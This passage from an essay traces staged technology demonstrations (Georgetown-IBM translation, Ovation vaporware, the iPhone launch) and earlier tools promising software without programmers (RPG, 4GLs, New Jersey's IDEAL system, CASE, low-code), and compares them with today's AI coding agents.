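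Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had hired in 1951 to study machine translation, came to doubt that the same was true of language. In 1960 he gave the example of a boy who is looking for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a playpen because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. Neither the grammar nor the neighbouring words show which pen is meant, so no number of rules like Garvin's would have been enough without knowledge of how big things are and much else about the world.

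Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the belief that an early success shows that continuing in the same way will reach the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used the idea to criticise optimism about AI in general. He compared the fallacy to climbing a hill and concluding that you will reach the sky if you keep going.

The fallacy does not mean the goal is impossible. Current AI systems can translate the sentence about the pen, and Dreyfus's wider doubts about AI have held up poorly. But these systems learned from enormous amounts of text rather than using hand-written codes like Garvin's, so the 1954 demonstration was poor evidence about how or when machines would succeed.

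An evaluator can apply the same idea by asking whether the missing work resembles the work already done. Extending the salon booking app's price list from ten haircuts to fifty repeats work the founder has already done. Making the app safe for 500 salons to share is a different kind of work, and a good price list is little evidence that the founder can do it.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964, the government agencies that funded machine translation set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to find out what they were getting for their money. ALPAC (1966) reported that when Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, people had to correct the output. The corrected translations took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translations.

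The committee also cited a test in which readers of uncorrected machine translations of Russian physics papers were 21 percent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 percent lower. Correcting the machine translations reduced the loss of comprehension to 13 percent.

ALPAC printed recent output from four systems, all translating the same article on space biology. One system, essentially Georgetown's, left many words in Russian and translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee placed 11 sentences from the 1954 system, including "TNT is produced from coal", next to these samples and remarked that the older translations were more readable. It called such early results "deceptively encouraging".

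Hutchins (1996) considers this comparison a major flaw, because the later systems had to translate an unprepared article, while the 1954 system handled only sentences built for it. The criticism is fair, though ALPAC did describe the 1954 sentences as "simple, or selected, text". The 1954 demonstration initially made machine translation look easy, and 12 years later it made more serious systems look like a step backwards.

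ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and recommended tools to help human translators instead. In Science, Nelson (1967) described the outcome as a victory for "plain untransistorized man". The report ended most American government funding of the field for about 20 years, although Georgetown's funding had already stopped in 1963. ALPAC put total spending at about $20 million. Hutchins thinks American research received nearer $12 million or $13 million, because the total included computer equipment and other work.

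One of the four systems that ALPAC cited as discouraging came from a company founded by Peter Toma, who had left Georgetown in 1962. The system was a forerunner of Systran, which the US Air Force and later the European Commission used for many years. Its translation of a real article was clumsy, but it was closer to a product than the system that produced the fluent sentences of 1954, so an investor who compared only the quality of the English would have chosen the wrong system.

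### Ovation and the word "vaporware"

The Georgetown–IBM program ran, but it is less clear how much of Ovation, a business software package, existed. Thomas Gregory founded Ovation Technologies in Massachusetts in December 1982 to compete with Lotus 1-2-3, the leading spreadsheet for the new IBM PC. According to Smarter MSP, a trade site, the package was to include word processing, a spreadsheet, data management and communications.

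Ovation Technologies demonstrated its Ovation software at trade shows and at a press conference in Windows on the World, the restaurant at the top of the World Trade Center. Trade journalists were impressed, and one magazine put it on the cover. In November 1983 the weekly InfoWorld ran the headline "Ovation integrates five applications", in the present tense. Tandy, the owner of Radio Shack, agreed to distribute the software and promote it with its Tandy 2000 computer. By the end of 1984 Ovation Technologies had filed for bankruptcy without releasing anything.

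Accounts of the company's fundraising seem to conflict. According to one, it raised several million dollars, while according to another, it faked the demonstration in a failed attempt to raise enough to finish the product. Both could be true if early investors paid for the launch but nobody would pay to finish the product.

Accounts of the software are also hard to reconcile. Executives reportedly admitted later that Ovation had never existed, and Laurie Flynn wrote in The New York Times in 1995 that it was widely considered "the mother of all vaporware". But the company had a chief software designer, and raising money to finish a product suggests that someone had started it. The demonstration may have used fragments of working code, or it may have been only a series of screens. Neither Tandy nor a magazine writer could have told which by watching a scripted presentation.

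The word "vaporware" was new in the early 1980s. In 1982 Ann Winblad, who ran an accounting software company, asked two Microsoft engineers whether Microsoft would keep developing Xenix, an operating system her products depended on. One of them said it was basically vaporware. Winblad passed the word on to Esther Dyson, who published an influential industry newsletter. In November 1983, after seeing products at a trade show that fell short of their advertising, Dyson defined vaporware as "good ideas incompletely implemented". The meaning then widened to include software that was very late or never arrived.

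Vaporware could also harm rivals with finished products, because customers might wait for the announced product instead of buying. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused IBM of announcing a powerful computer prematurely to take sales from a competitor, Control Data. IBM's machine took another two years to arrive.

### Experiments, displays and scenes of use

In 1988, the sociologist Harry Collins suggested why such events persuade people. He distinguished an experiment, whose outcome is uncertain, from a display of virtuosity, in which experts show the public something they already know how to do. One of his examples was a 1984 British test in which the state electricity company crashed a train at 100 miles an hour into a container for spent nuclear fuel. The container stayed sealed. To television viewers this looked like an experiment, but the engineers had good reason to expect the result.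 Critics objected that the company had chosen the conditions, and that surviving this crash did not prove the container would survive every other kind.

By this definition, the Georgetown–IBM event was a display. Before Sheridan wrote the program, people who knew no Russian had worked through the sentences by hand, following the rules on a set of cards. The event would have been closer to an experiment if a reporter had been able to supply a new sentence using words from the dictionary.

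At a conference in England in 1961, a group led by Ariadne Lukjanow, who had also left Georgetown, showed excellent machine translations from the newspaper Pravda but refused to try any other Russian text. Hutchins concludes that the group had clearly deceived the audience.

A real experiment can be hard to interpret, though. Collins also discussed an American test that crashed a remotely piloted airliner carrying a fuel additive meant to prevent a fireball. The plane burned, but supporters of the additive argued that the plane had hit the ground at the wrong angle, making the test harsher than planned. Likewise, if the booking app crashes on an evaluator's data, the cause could be a mistake that takes ten minutes to fix or a design that cannot work. The evaluator has to look into the failure before drawing a conclusion.

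In a 2009 study, Wally Smith analysed demonstrations of information technology as a kind of theatre. The presenter acts out somebody using the technology, and the audience watches an imagined workplace as well as a machine. When the founder of the booking app plays a receptionist, for example, the imaginary customer knows which haircut she wants and the phone never rings. The audience may come away believing that salons would use the app, although it has seen only the founder use it. The operator who knew no Russian played a similar part in 1954, making it easy to imagine an office where nobody needed to know the language.

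The programmer and blogger Joel Spolsky wrote in 2002 that people who are not programmers judge how finished software is by its screens, and that the user interface accounts for only about a tenth of the work. He had once shown a client's executives a nearly complete system with plain, temporary graphics, and they spent the meeting complaining about its appearance. He advised programmers to make unfinished features look unfinished. This is one practitioner's view, and the one-tenth figure is a guess. It also doesn't fully explain Ovation, since the trade journalists and Tandy's managers knew much more about computers than the average customer.

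### Fragile demonstrations that became products

A staged demonstration is not a reliable warning sign, since Apple's presentation of the iPhone on 9 January 2007 was also heavily staged. Fred Vogelstein, who interviewed Apple engineers for The New York Times Magazine in 2013, reported that the phone could play part of a song or video but often crashed before the end. It usually worked if Steve Jobs sent an email and then browsed the web, but might fail if he reversed the order. The engineers called the sequence of tasks that worked the "golden path", and Jobs rehearsed it for days. He had several phones on stage in case one ran out of memory. The engineers had also set the phones to show full signal strength regardless of the actual signal.

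Apple began selling the iPhone less than six months later. An investor who had learned about the staging in January might have wrongly expected another Ovation.

Microsoft Windows also looked like vaporware for a while. Time's *Computers* (1986) reported that Microsoft had missed four release dates, the first in April 1984. In June 1985 its vice president Steven Ballmer promised Windows "before the snow falls", and the company met that deadline with a day to spare.

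Famous failures give a biased picture of how often staged demonstrations fail to lead to products. Bankruptcies and lawsuits often reveal that a demonstration was staged, while successful companies have little reason to disclose it. Suppose that out of 100 staged demonstrations, 80 lead to products and 20 do not. If the staging becomes public in half of the failures but only 5 percent of the successes, people will know of ten failures and four successes. Judging from those cases, they will think that 71 percent of staged demonstrations fail, when the true figure is 20 percent.

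A fairer sample would include every product announced in the same market over the same period, whatever happened to it later. InfoWorld provided a small one in May 1984, when it checked on four competing packages for running several programs together on a PC.

| Product | Announced | By May 1984 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visi On | November 1982 | On sale, late and with two applications | Its maker, VisiCorp, got into financial trouble |
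| DESQ | April 1983 | Not on sale | Its maker was selling a successor, DESQview, by 1985 |
| Windows | Autumn 1983 | Not on sale | On sale in November 1985 |
| Ovation | November 1983 | Not on sale | Never released |

All four products shipped late or never appeared, but three of the companies eventually sold a product. Punctuality was a poor guide to success. Visi On reached customers first, yet Time lists VisiCorp among the companies that went bankrupt or had to merge, while Windows later dominated the market. Four products are too few to estimate a failure rate. Joe Mohen, writing in Network World in 1989, guessed that 10 percent of software products did not exist when their makers announced them. He called this an epidemic, although his guess implies that most announced products existed in some form.

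The iPhone and the 1954 translator differed in the kind of work that remained. Apple's engineers had to fix faults in a design that could do the job, and they had the money and people to do it. Garvin's codes could not have become a general translator no matter how long anyone worked on them. Neither audience could tell from the demonstration which kind of work remained.

### Costs and knowledge of the limits

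Each of these demonstrations took far more money or skill than a founder now needs to stage one. The computer IBM used in its 1954 demonstration rented for $15,000 a month, when the world had only about 100 general-purpose computers. Apple spent $150 million developing the iPhone, by one estimate. Because of the expense, these demonstrations were evidence of money and engineering skill, but they did not show when a product would arrive.

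The people who built the older demonstrations also knew what was missing. Apple's engineers knew which tasks crashed the phone and planned the presentation around them. Garvin knew which parts of Russian his sentences avoided, and in 1967 he published a frank account of the limitations. The people promoting a demonstration did not always share this knowledge. A year after the New York event, Dostert still claimed it had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation". A sceptical funder in 1954 would have learned more by talking to Garvin. Today, a founder who has never read their app's code may not know what is missing, and there may be nobody else to ask.

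## Earlier tools that promised quick software without programmers

Since about 1960, companies have sold tools that make the first version of a program much cheaper to build, often promising that customers would need fewer programmers or none. These tools resemble AI coding more closely than Ovation or the Georgetown–IBM translator did, because ordinary customers could use them to make programs that worked. Most were useful for a narrower range of work than their sellers suggested.

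### Program generators

A program generator takes a description of a program and writes the code. Users of IBM's Report Program Generator (RPG), from about 1960, filled in printed sheets describing the file to read, the calculations to do and the layout of the page. RPG turned these into a program that read each record, did the calculations and printed a line of the report. Businesses needed huge numbers of these reports, nearly all with the same structure, so RPG saved much repetitive work. IBM still supports a version of RPG, but it has grown into a full programming language used by programmers.

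The Last One, a program for owners of the new microcomputers, went on sale in Britain in 1981. The user described the files and steps of a new program by choosing from menus, and The Last One arranged the steps in a flowchart and wrote the program in BASIC, the usual language of those machines. Its maker, D.J. "AI" Systems, chose the name because The Last One was supposed to be the last program anyone would need to write. It could produce programs that stored, looked up and printed records. But the menus offered only the steps its author had foreseen, and an owner who needed anything else had to edit the BASIC or find someone who could.

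Editing the generated code by hand caused trouble later. Suppose a salon owner generates a booking program and a friend changes the code to allow 45-minute appointments. If the owner then changes the original description and generates the program again, the new version won't include the friend's edit. Someone has to redo the edit after each regeneration, or the owner has to stop using the generator.

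### Fourth-generation languages

A fourth-generation language, or 4GL, lets the user state the result they want instead of the steps for getting it. COBOL was the standard business language of the third generation. To find out how much each salon in a chain has earned, a COBOL programmer writes code to describe the file, open it, read every record, keep the totals and lay out the page. A 4GL user writes something close to "sum revenue by salon", and the software works out the steps.

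The consultant James Martin made the best-known case for fourth-generation languages in *Application Development Without Programmers* (1982). Companies had waiting lists of several years for new software, and the number of computers was growing much faster than the number of programmers. Martin concluded that most computers would have to work at least partly without programmers. Employees would write their own queries and reports, and analysts would build larger applications while the future users watched and commented. One of his success stories was the Santa Fe railway, where operations staff had built a large system for tracking freight. In a later book he proposed calling a language fourth-generation only if it produced results in a tenth of the time COBOL took.

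INPUT's *Fourth Generation Languages Update* (1985), a market research report subtitled "Potential Unrealized", called the claims made for these languages "all too familiar" to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. Because COBOL used English words, people had once hoped that managers would be able to read programs written in it.

Measured results were mixed. In 1988, Santosh Misra and Paul Jalics compared versions of a small business application written in COBOL and in two 4GLs. The 4GL versions were much shorter, but they did not consistently take less time to write, and they ran far more slowly. Slowness hardly matters when one manager requests an occasional report, but it matters a great deal when hundreds of clerks are using the same computer.

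### New Jersey's motor-vehicle system

In November 1983 New Jersey hired Price Waterhouse, an accounting firm with a computer consulting business, to build a system for its driver and vehicle records under a contract worth up to $6.5 million. The state did not invite competing bids because, according to the motor-vehicle division, it needed the system quickly to carry out new insurance laws. Price Waterhouse chose to write it in IDEAL, a fourth-generation language (4GL) from Applied Data Research (ADR) of Princeton that had more than 600 customers.

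Sworn testimony in the New Jersey Assembly Law, Public Safety and Defense Committee's *Public Hearing* (1985) suggests that the main problem was visible early. Technicians at the state data centre tested IDEAL in the spring of 1984 and found that it used too much computer time. Robert Meybohm, the centre's acting director, testified that he told William Driscoll, the Price Waterhouse partner in charge, that IDEAL was not mature enough for a centre that also served the police and courts around the clock. Meybohm said Driscoll's advisers expected ADR to release better versions before the system went live and considered IDEAL a prudent risk.

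About half the programming was complete in late October, when an ADR engineer mentioned at a meeting that the system might respond slowly if the state connected many terminals (the screens and keyboards that clerks used). Price Waterhouse arranged tests in which motor-vehicle employees stopped their normal work at three in the afternoon and entered transactions into the new system until eight. The tests began with 40 terminals and eventually used about 150.

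In these tests the system handled its tasks correctly, including creating licences and registrations, but slowly. The data centre aimed to respond within five seconds. Meybohm, quoting from memory, said that fewer than 10 percent of transactions finished within ten. John Singel, Price Waterhouse's technical adviser, had found the results more encouraging because at least one test processed nearly as many transactions as the system would face in real use. He told the committee that his team had been "a bit fooled". Unusually, adding terminals slowed IDEAL much more than adding transactions did, so a test with a realistic number of transactions but too few terminals could look reassuring.

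Price Waterhouse installed the system in ten stages between January and June 1985. In October, the Asbury Park Press article *Panel votes to subpoena witness in computer probe* (1985) reported that 1.4 million transactions had not been entered, that thousands of licences and registrations were late, and that the resulting overtime cost $160,000 a month. Some drivers had renewed their registrations and carried valid papers, but the computer gave the police out-of-date information about them.

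Part of the work ran overnight in batches, where a slow program can create a backlog that keeps growing. If a program takes ten hours to process a day's transactions but can run for only eight hours each night, it leaves a fifth of them unprocessed and is a full day behind after five days.

Price Waterhouse accepted responsibility for the repair, which the newspaper said might take up to a year. On 7 October, the state's technicians installed a temporary link that let the police search the waiting transactions as well as the old records. The next day, Driscoll told the committee that about 20 Price Waterhouse staff were rewriting the overnight programs in COBOL and would finish by mid-November.

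Singel did not plan to replace IDEAL everywhere, because programs written in it were relatively easy to maintain and change. He estimated that 10 percent of the programs used 90 percent of the computer's resources, and gave the example of cutting a ten-hour job to two hours. If rewriting made all of those programs five times as fast, they would use 18 percent of the original resources instead of 90. The other programs would be unchanged and still use 10 percent, so the total would fall to 28 percent.

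The witnesses disagreed about who had been warned and when. Robert Kline, the acting head of the motor-vehicle division, said nobody there knew until July 1985 that the system would not work, but Meybohm testified that he had warned Kline in the spring of 1984. Joseph Farrelly of ADR said the company had advised Price Waterhouse in September 1984 to write the busiest parts of the system in COBOL. Singel said the engineer's remark in October was the only warning. ADR put its advice in writing in February 1985, when the programming was nearly complete.

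All of these people had reasons to blame someone else. The state had paid about $5.5 million by then and was withholding another $1.4 million. The committee was asking about $35,000 that Price Waterhouse had spent on tickets to Republican fund-raising balls. Driscoll said the purchases had nothing to do with the contract. The committee published its *Report on the investigation into the contract* in January 1986, and the New Jersey State Commission of Investigation published a report in June.

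A senior state lawyer called IDEAL "grossly inadequate" for the job. Singel's repair plan suggests a narrower criticism, that Price Waterhouse should not have used it for the few programs that handled most of the processing. The system's functions were mostly right, and Singel thought at least 70 percent of the work on the main part of the system was still usable. A clerk at a single terminal could have demonstrated the system successfully in 1984.

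### What prototyping gains and loses

Supporters of 4GLs often recommended building a prototype before settling the requirements. *Prototyping Versus Specifying* (Boehm, Gray and Seewaldt, 1984) tested this with seven small student teams at the University of California, Los Angeles. Every team built the same interactive tool for estimating the cost of software projects. Four teams wrote detailed specifications first, and three built a prototype, let people try it and then developed the final version.

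| | Result for the prototyping teams, compared with the specifying teams |
|---|---|
| Amount of code | About 40 percent less |
| Effort | About 45 percent less |
| Performance | Roughly the same |
| Ease of use and ease of learning | Better |
| Functionality and robustness | Somewhat worse |
| Coherence of the design and ease of integration | Worse |

The prototyping teams saved effort mainly by writing less code. They wrote 60 percent as much code as the specifying teams with 55 percent of the effort, which is only about 9 percent more code per hour. Boehm and colleagues suggested that prototyping discouraged teams from adding features of marginal value. Adding a feature to a prototype used to take days of programming, but with a coding agent it takes a sentence, just as it does in a specification, so today's prototypes may not encourage the same restraint.

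The experiment supports both sides of the argument about prototypes. Users preferred the prototyped products, but those products handled errors less well and would have been harder to combine with other software. Brooks's factor of nine is supposed to cover both kinds of work. The products had only 2,000 to 4,000 instructions each, and nobody had to maintain them for years. The percentages are also rough, because the experiment compared only three teams with four.

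In a smaller follow-up, Mathiassen, Seewaldt and Stage (1995) had two teams mix the methods, choosing at each stage, based on the biggest remaining risks, whether to write a specification or build a prototype. The researchers found that the products were at least comparable to the earlier ones in functionality, robustness, ease of use and ease of learning. This suggests that a team can get most of the benefits of a prototype without all of its weaknesses, though two teams are very little evidence.

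A prototype could also become the product. EDP Analyzer (1981), a newsletter about data processing, described a company that developed its purchasing system this way. The data processing department told employees that each version was not final, but let them keep using it for real work and improved it based on their advice. The last prototype, with about 13,000 lines of code, became the production system without being rewritten. Unlike a founder's demonstration, it had already been used daily for a long time by the people who would depend on it.

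### Computer-aided software engineering

In the late 1980s, attention moved from languages to diagrams. With computer-aided software engineering, or CASE, an analyst drew diagrams of the kinds of information a business kept, how they were related and what happened to them. For the booking app, the diagrams might show that each appointment belongs to one client and one salon, and that a cancellation frees the slot. The tools checked the diagrams for contradictions, and more advanced ones generated a database and much of the program from them. In theory, when the business changed, people would update the diagrams and generate the code again.

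The best-known figures on the use of CASE tools come from the researcher Chris Kemerer, who in 1992 cited an estimate that, one year after introduction, 70 percent of the tools were never used, 25 percent were used by only one group, and 5 percent were widely used but not to capacity. Writers have repeated these figures far more often than anyone has checked them, but other evidence was also discouraging. In 1989 IBM announced a plan to connect different companies' CASE tools through a shared store of diagrams, but it gave up the plan within a few years. In 1993, when the US Defense Department was preparing to buy CASE tools for use across its services, the GAO warned that there was still little evidence that they improved productivity or quality.

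Kemerer argued that the tools were hard to learn rather than useless, so a team's first projects with them could easily take longer than before. A manager who judged a tool by its first project might therefore abandon it just before it began to help. AI-built prototypes have the opposite problem, since the first result comes quickly and the costs tend to come later.

CASE also required people to diagram the software's structure before any code existed. Cito and Bork point out that in vibe coding the code comes first, and a description of its structure may never exist. Drawing the diagrams was tedious, but it forced somebody to settle questions such as whether a client could belong to two salons.

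### Visual and low-code tools

Visual tools succeeded with a more modest promise. Microsoft's Visual Basic, released in 1991, let people draw a window by dragging buttons and boxes into place, then write a little code to define what each button did. Many professional programmers adopted it, and so did office workers who built small programs for their departments.

In 2014 the research firm Forrester popularised the term "low-code" for platforms that extend this approach to whole business applications. On platforms such as OutSystems, Mendix and Microsoft's Power Apps, users define tables of data, arrange screens and set rules through menus. The platform supplies the rest of the application, including logins and a database, and usually runs it on the vendor's servers. Vendors promised that "citizen developers", employees with no training in programming, would build the software their departments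 needed. In 2021 the research firm Gartner predicted that 70 percent of new applications at large organisations would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, but it did not specify how many would be built without programmers.

Low-code tools work well for internal jobs such as requesting leave, approving expenses or recording inspections. The number of users is limited, a few hours of downtime is tolerable, and the vendor maintains the platform. Unusual requirements are harder to meet, and moving an application to another platform often means rebuilding it.

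An app built from safe components can still be insecure if its maker connects them wrongly. In 2021 the security company UpGuard found that 47 organisations, including American Airlines, Ford and several government bodies, had together exposed 38 million records through websites built with Microsoft Power Apps. Some contained Social Security numbers or details of vaccination appointments. A feature for sharing data made it public unless the maker also switched on a separate permission setting. Microsoft had documented this, but some of its own teams had made the same mistake. Microsoft later changed the default. In 2026 Red Access reported much the same problem with AI app builders.

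### What lasted from each wave

| Tools | What became cheap | What stayed costly | Who expected too much | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program generators | Standard reports and record-keeping programs | Anything the forms or menus did not cover | Owners who thought they would never need a programmer | RPG and report writers |
| Fourth-generation languages | Queries, reports and first versions | Speed with many simultaneous users | Managers who used one language for everything | Query languages and reporting tools |
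| CASE | Consistent diagrams and routine database code | Training, and keeping diagrams and code in step | Companies that expected savings on the first project | Database design tools and some code generators |
| Low-code | Forms, approvals and other internal applications | Unusual requirements, access rules and leaving the vendor | Makers who trusted the default settings | Internal business applications |

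The most successful of these tools is probably SQL, the language most databases use for queries. Donald Chamberlin and Raymond Boyce designed its first version at IBM in 1974, partly for people who would use a database only occasionally. Users describe the data they want, and the database system determines how to find it. SQL is now widely used, but programmers write most of it. Spreadsheets came closer to Martin's hope, since millions of people who don't consider themselves programmers use them to build working models.

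Most of the tools that lasted were good at a well-defined kind of task. The code behind a query or a report varies little from one business to the next, so a vendor could get it right once for all its customers. The promise of software without programmers failed partly because companies wanted more software as it became cheaper, including kinds that the tools could not produce.

### How coding agents differ

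The older tools had limits that agents do not share, so this history does not show that AI coding will also end up as a useful tool for small internal applications. The menus of The Last One covered only what its author had foreseen, while an agent can write nearly anything a programmer can, in the same languages. An agent can also edit existing code, including code that a person has changed by hand, so the salon owner's friend would not lose the 45-minute appointments. Cito and Bork think generative AI fulfils parts of the older promises that no earlier approach fully met, because people can describe what they want without first learning a tool's way of representing it.

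The larger difference is that agents can test and repair their work, whereas program generators only produced code. The tools that Cito and Bork propose for extracting rules from finished code could also prompt an agent to repair any violation, then check the program again. This could revive the useful part of CASE without requiring anyone to draw the diagrams first, though what the tools extract from messy code can be incomplete or misleading.

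New Jersey's repair would probably be much cheaper now. Current agents are good at migrations such as rewriting selected programs in another language, and one engineer could simulate several hundred terminals without keeping clerks until eight. An agent with access to such a test could also look for the slow programs itself. Someone would still have to know that the number of terminals mattered, or at least insist on testing with as many as the state would use.

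The older tools were more predictable than agents. Within its limits, a report generator added up revenue correctly every time, and two people who filled in a form the same way got the same program. An agent given the same request three times can produce three apps in very different condition, as da Mota found with Lovable. Agents are more useful because they lack the older tools' limits, but for the same reason a buyer knows less about what is inside a particular app.

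Past failures are therefore weak evidence that agents will stall where generators did. Agents' own mixed results on changing software are more informative.

Driscoll reportedly told Meybohm that better versions would arrive in time. That expectation is also more reasonable with coding agents than it was with IDEAL, because agents have improved more in the past year than most software tools do in a decade. But New Jersey needed the improvement by a particular date, and its contractor kept installing the system after worrying test results. A salon chain that expects the next model to fix its booking app can wait for that model, test the app with as many users as all 40 salons have, and only then cancel its old system.
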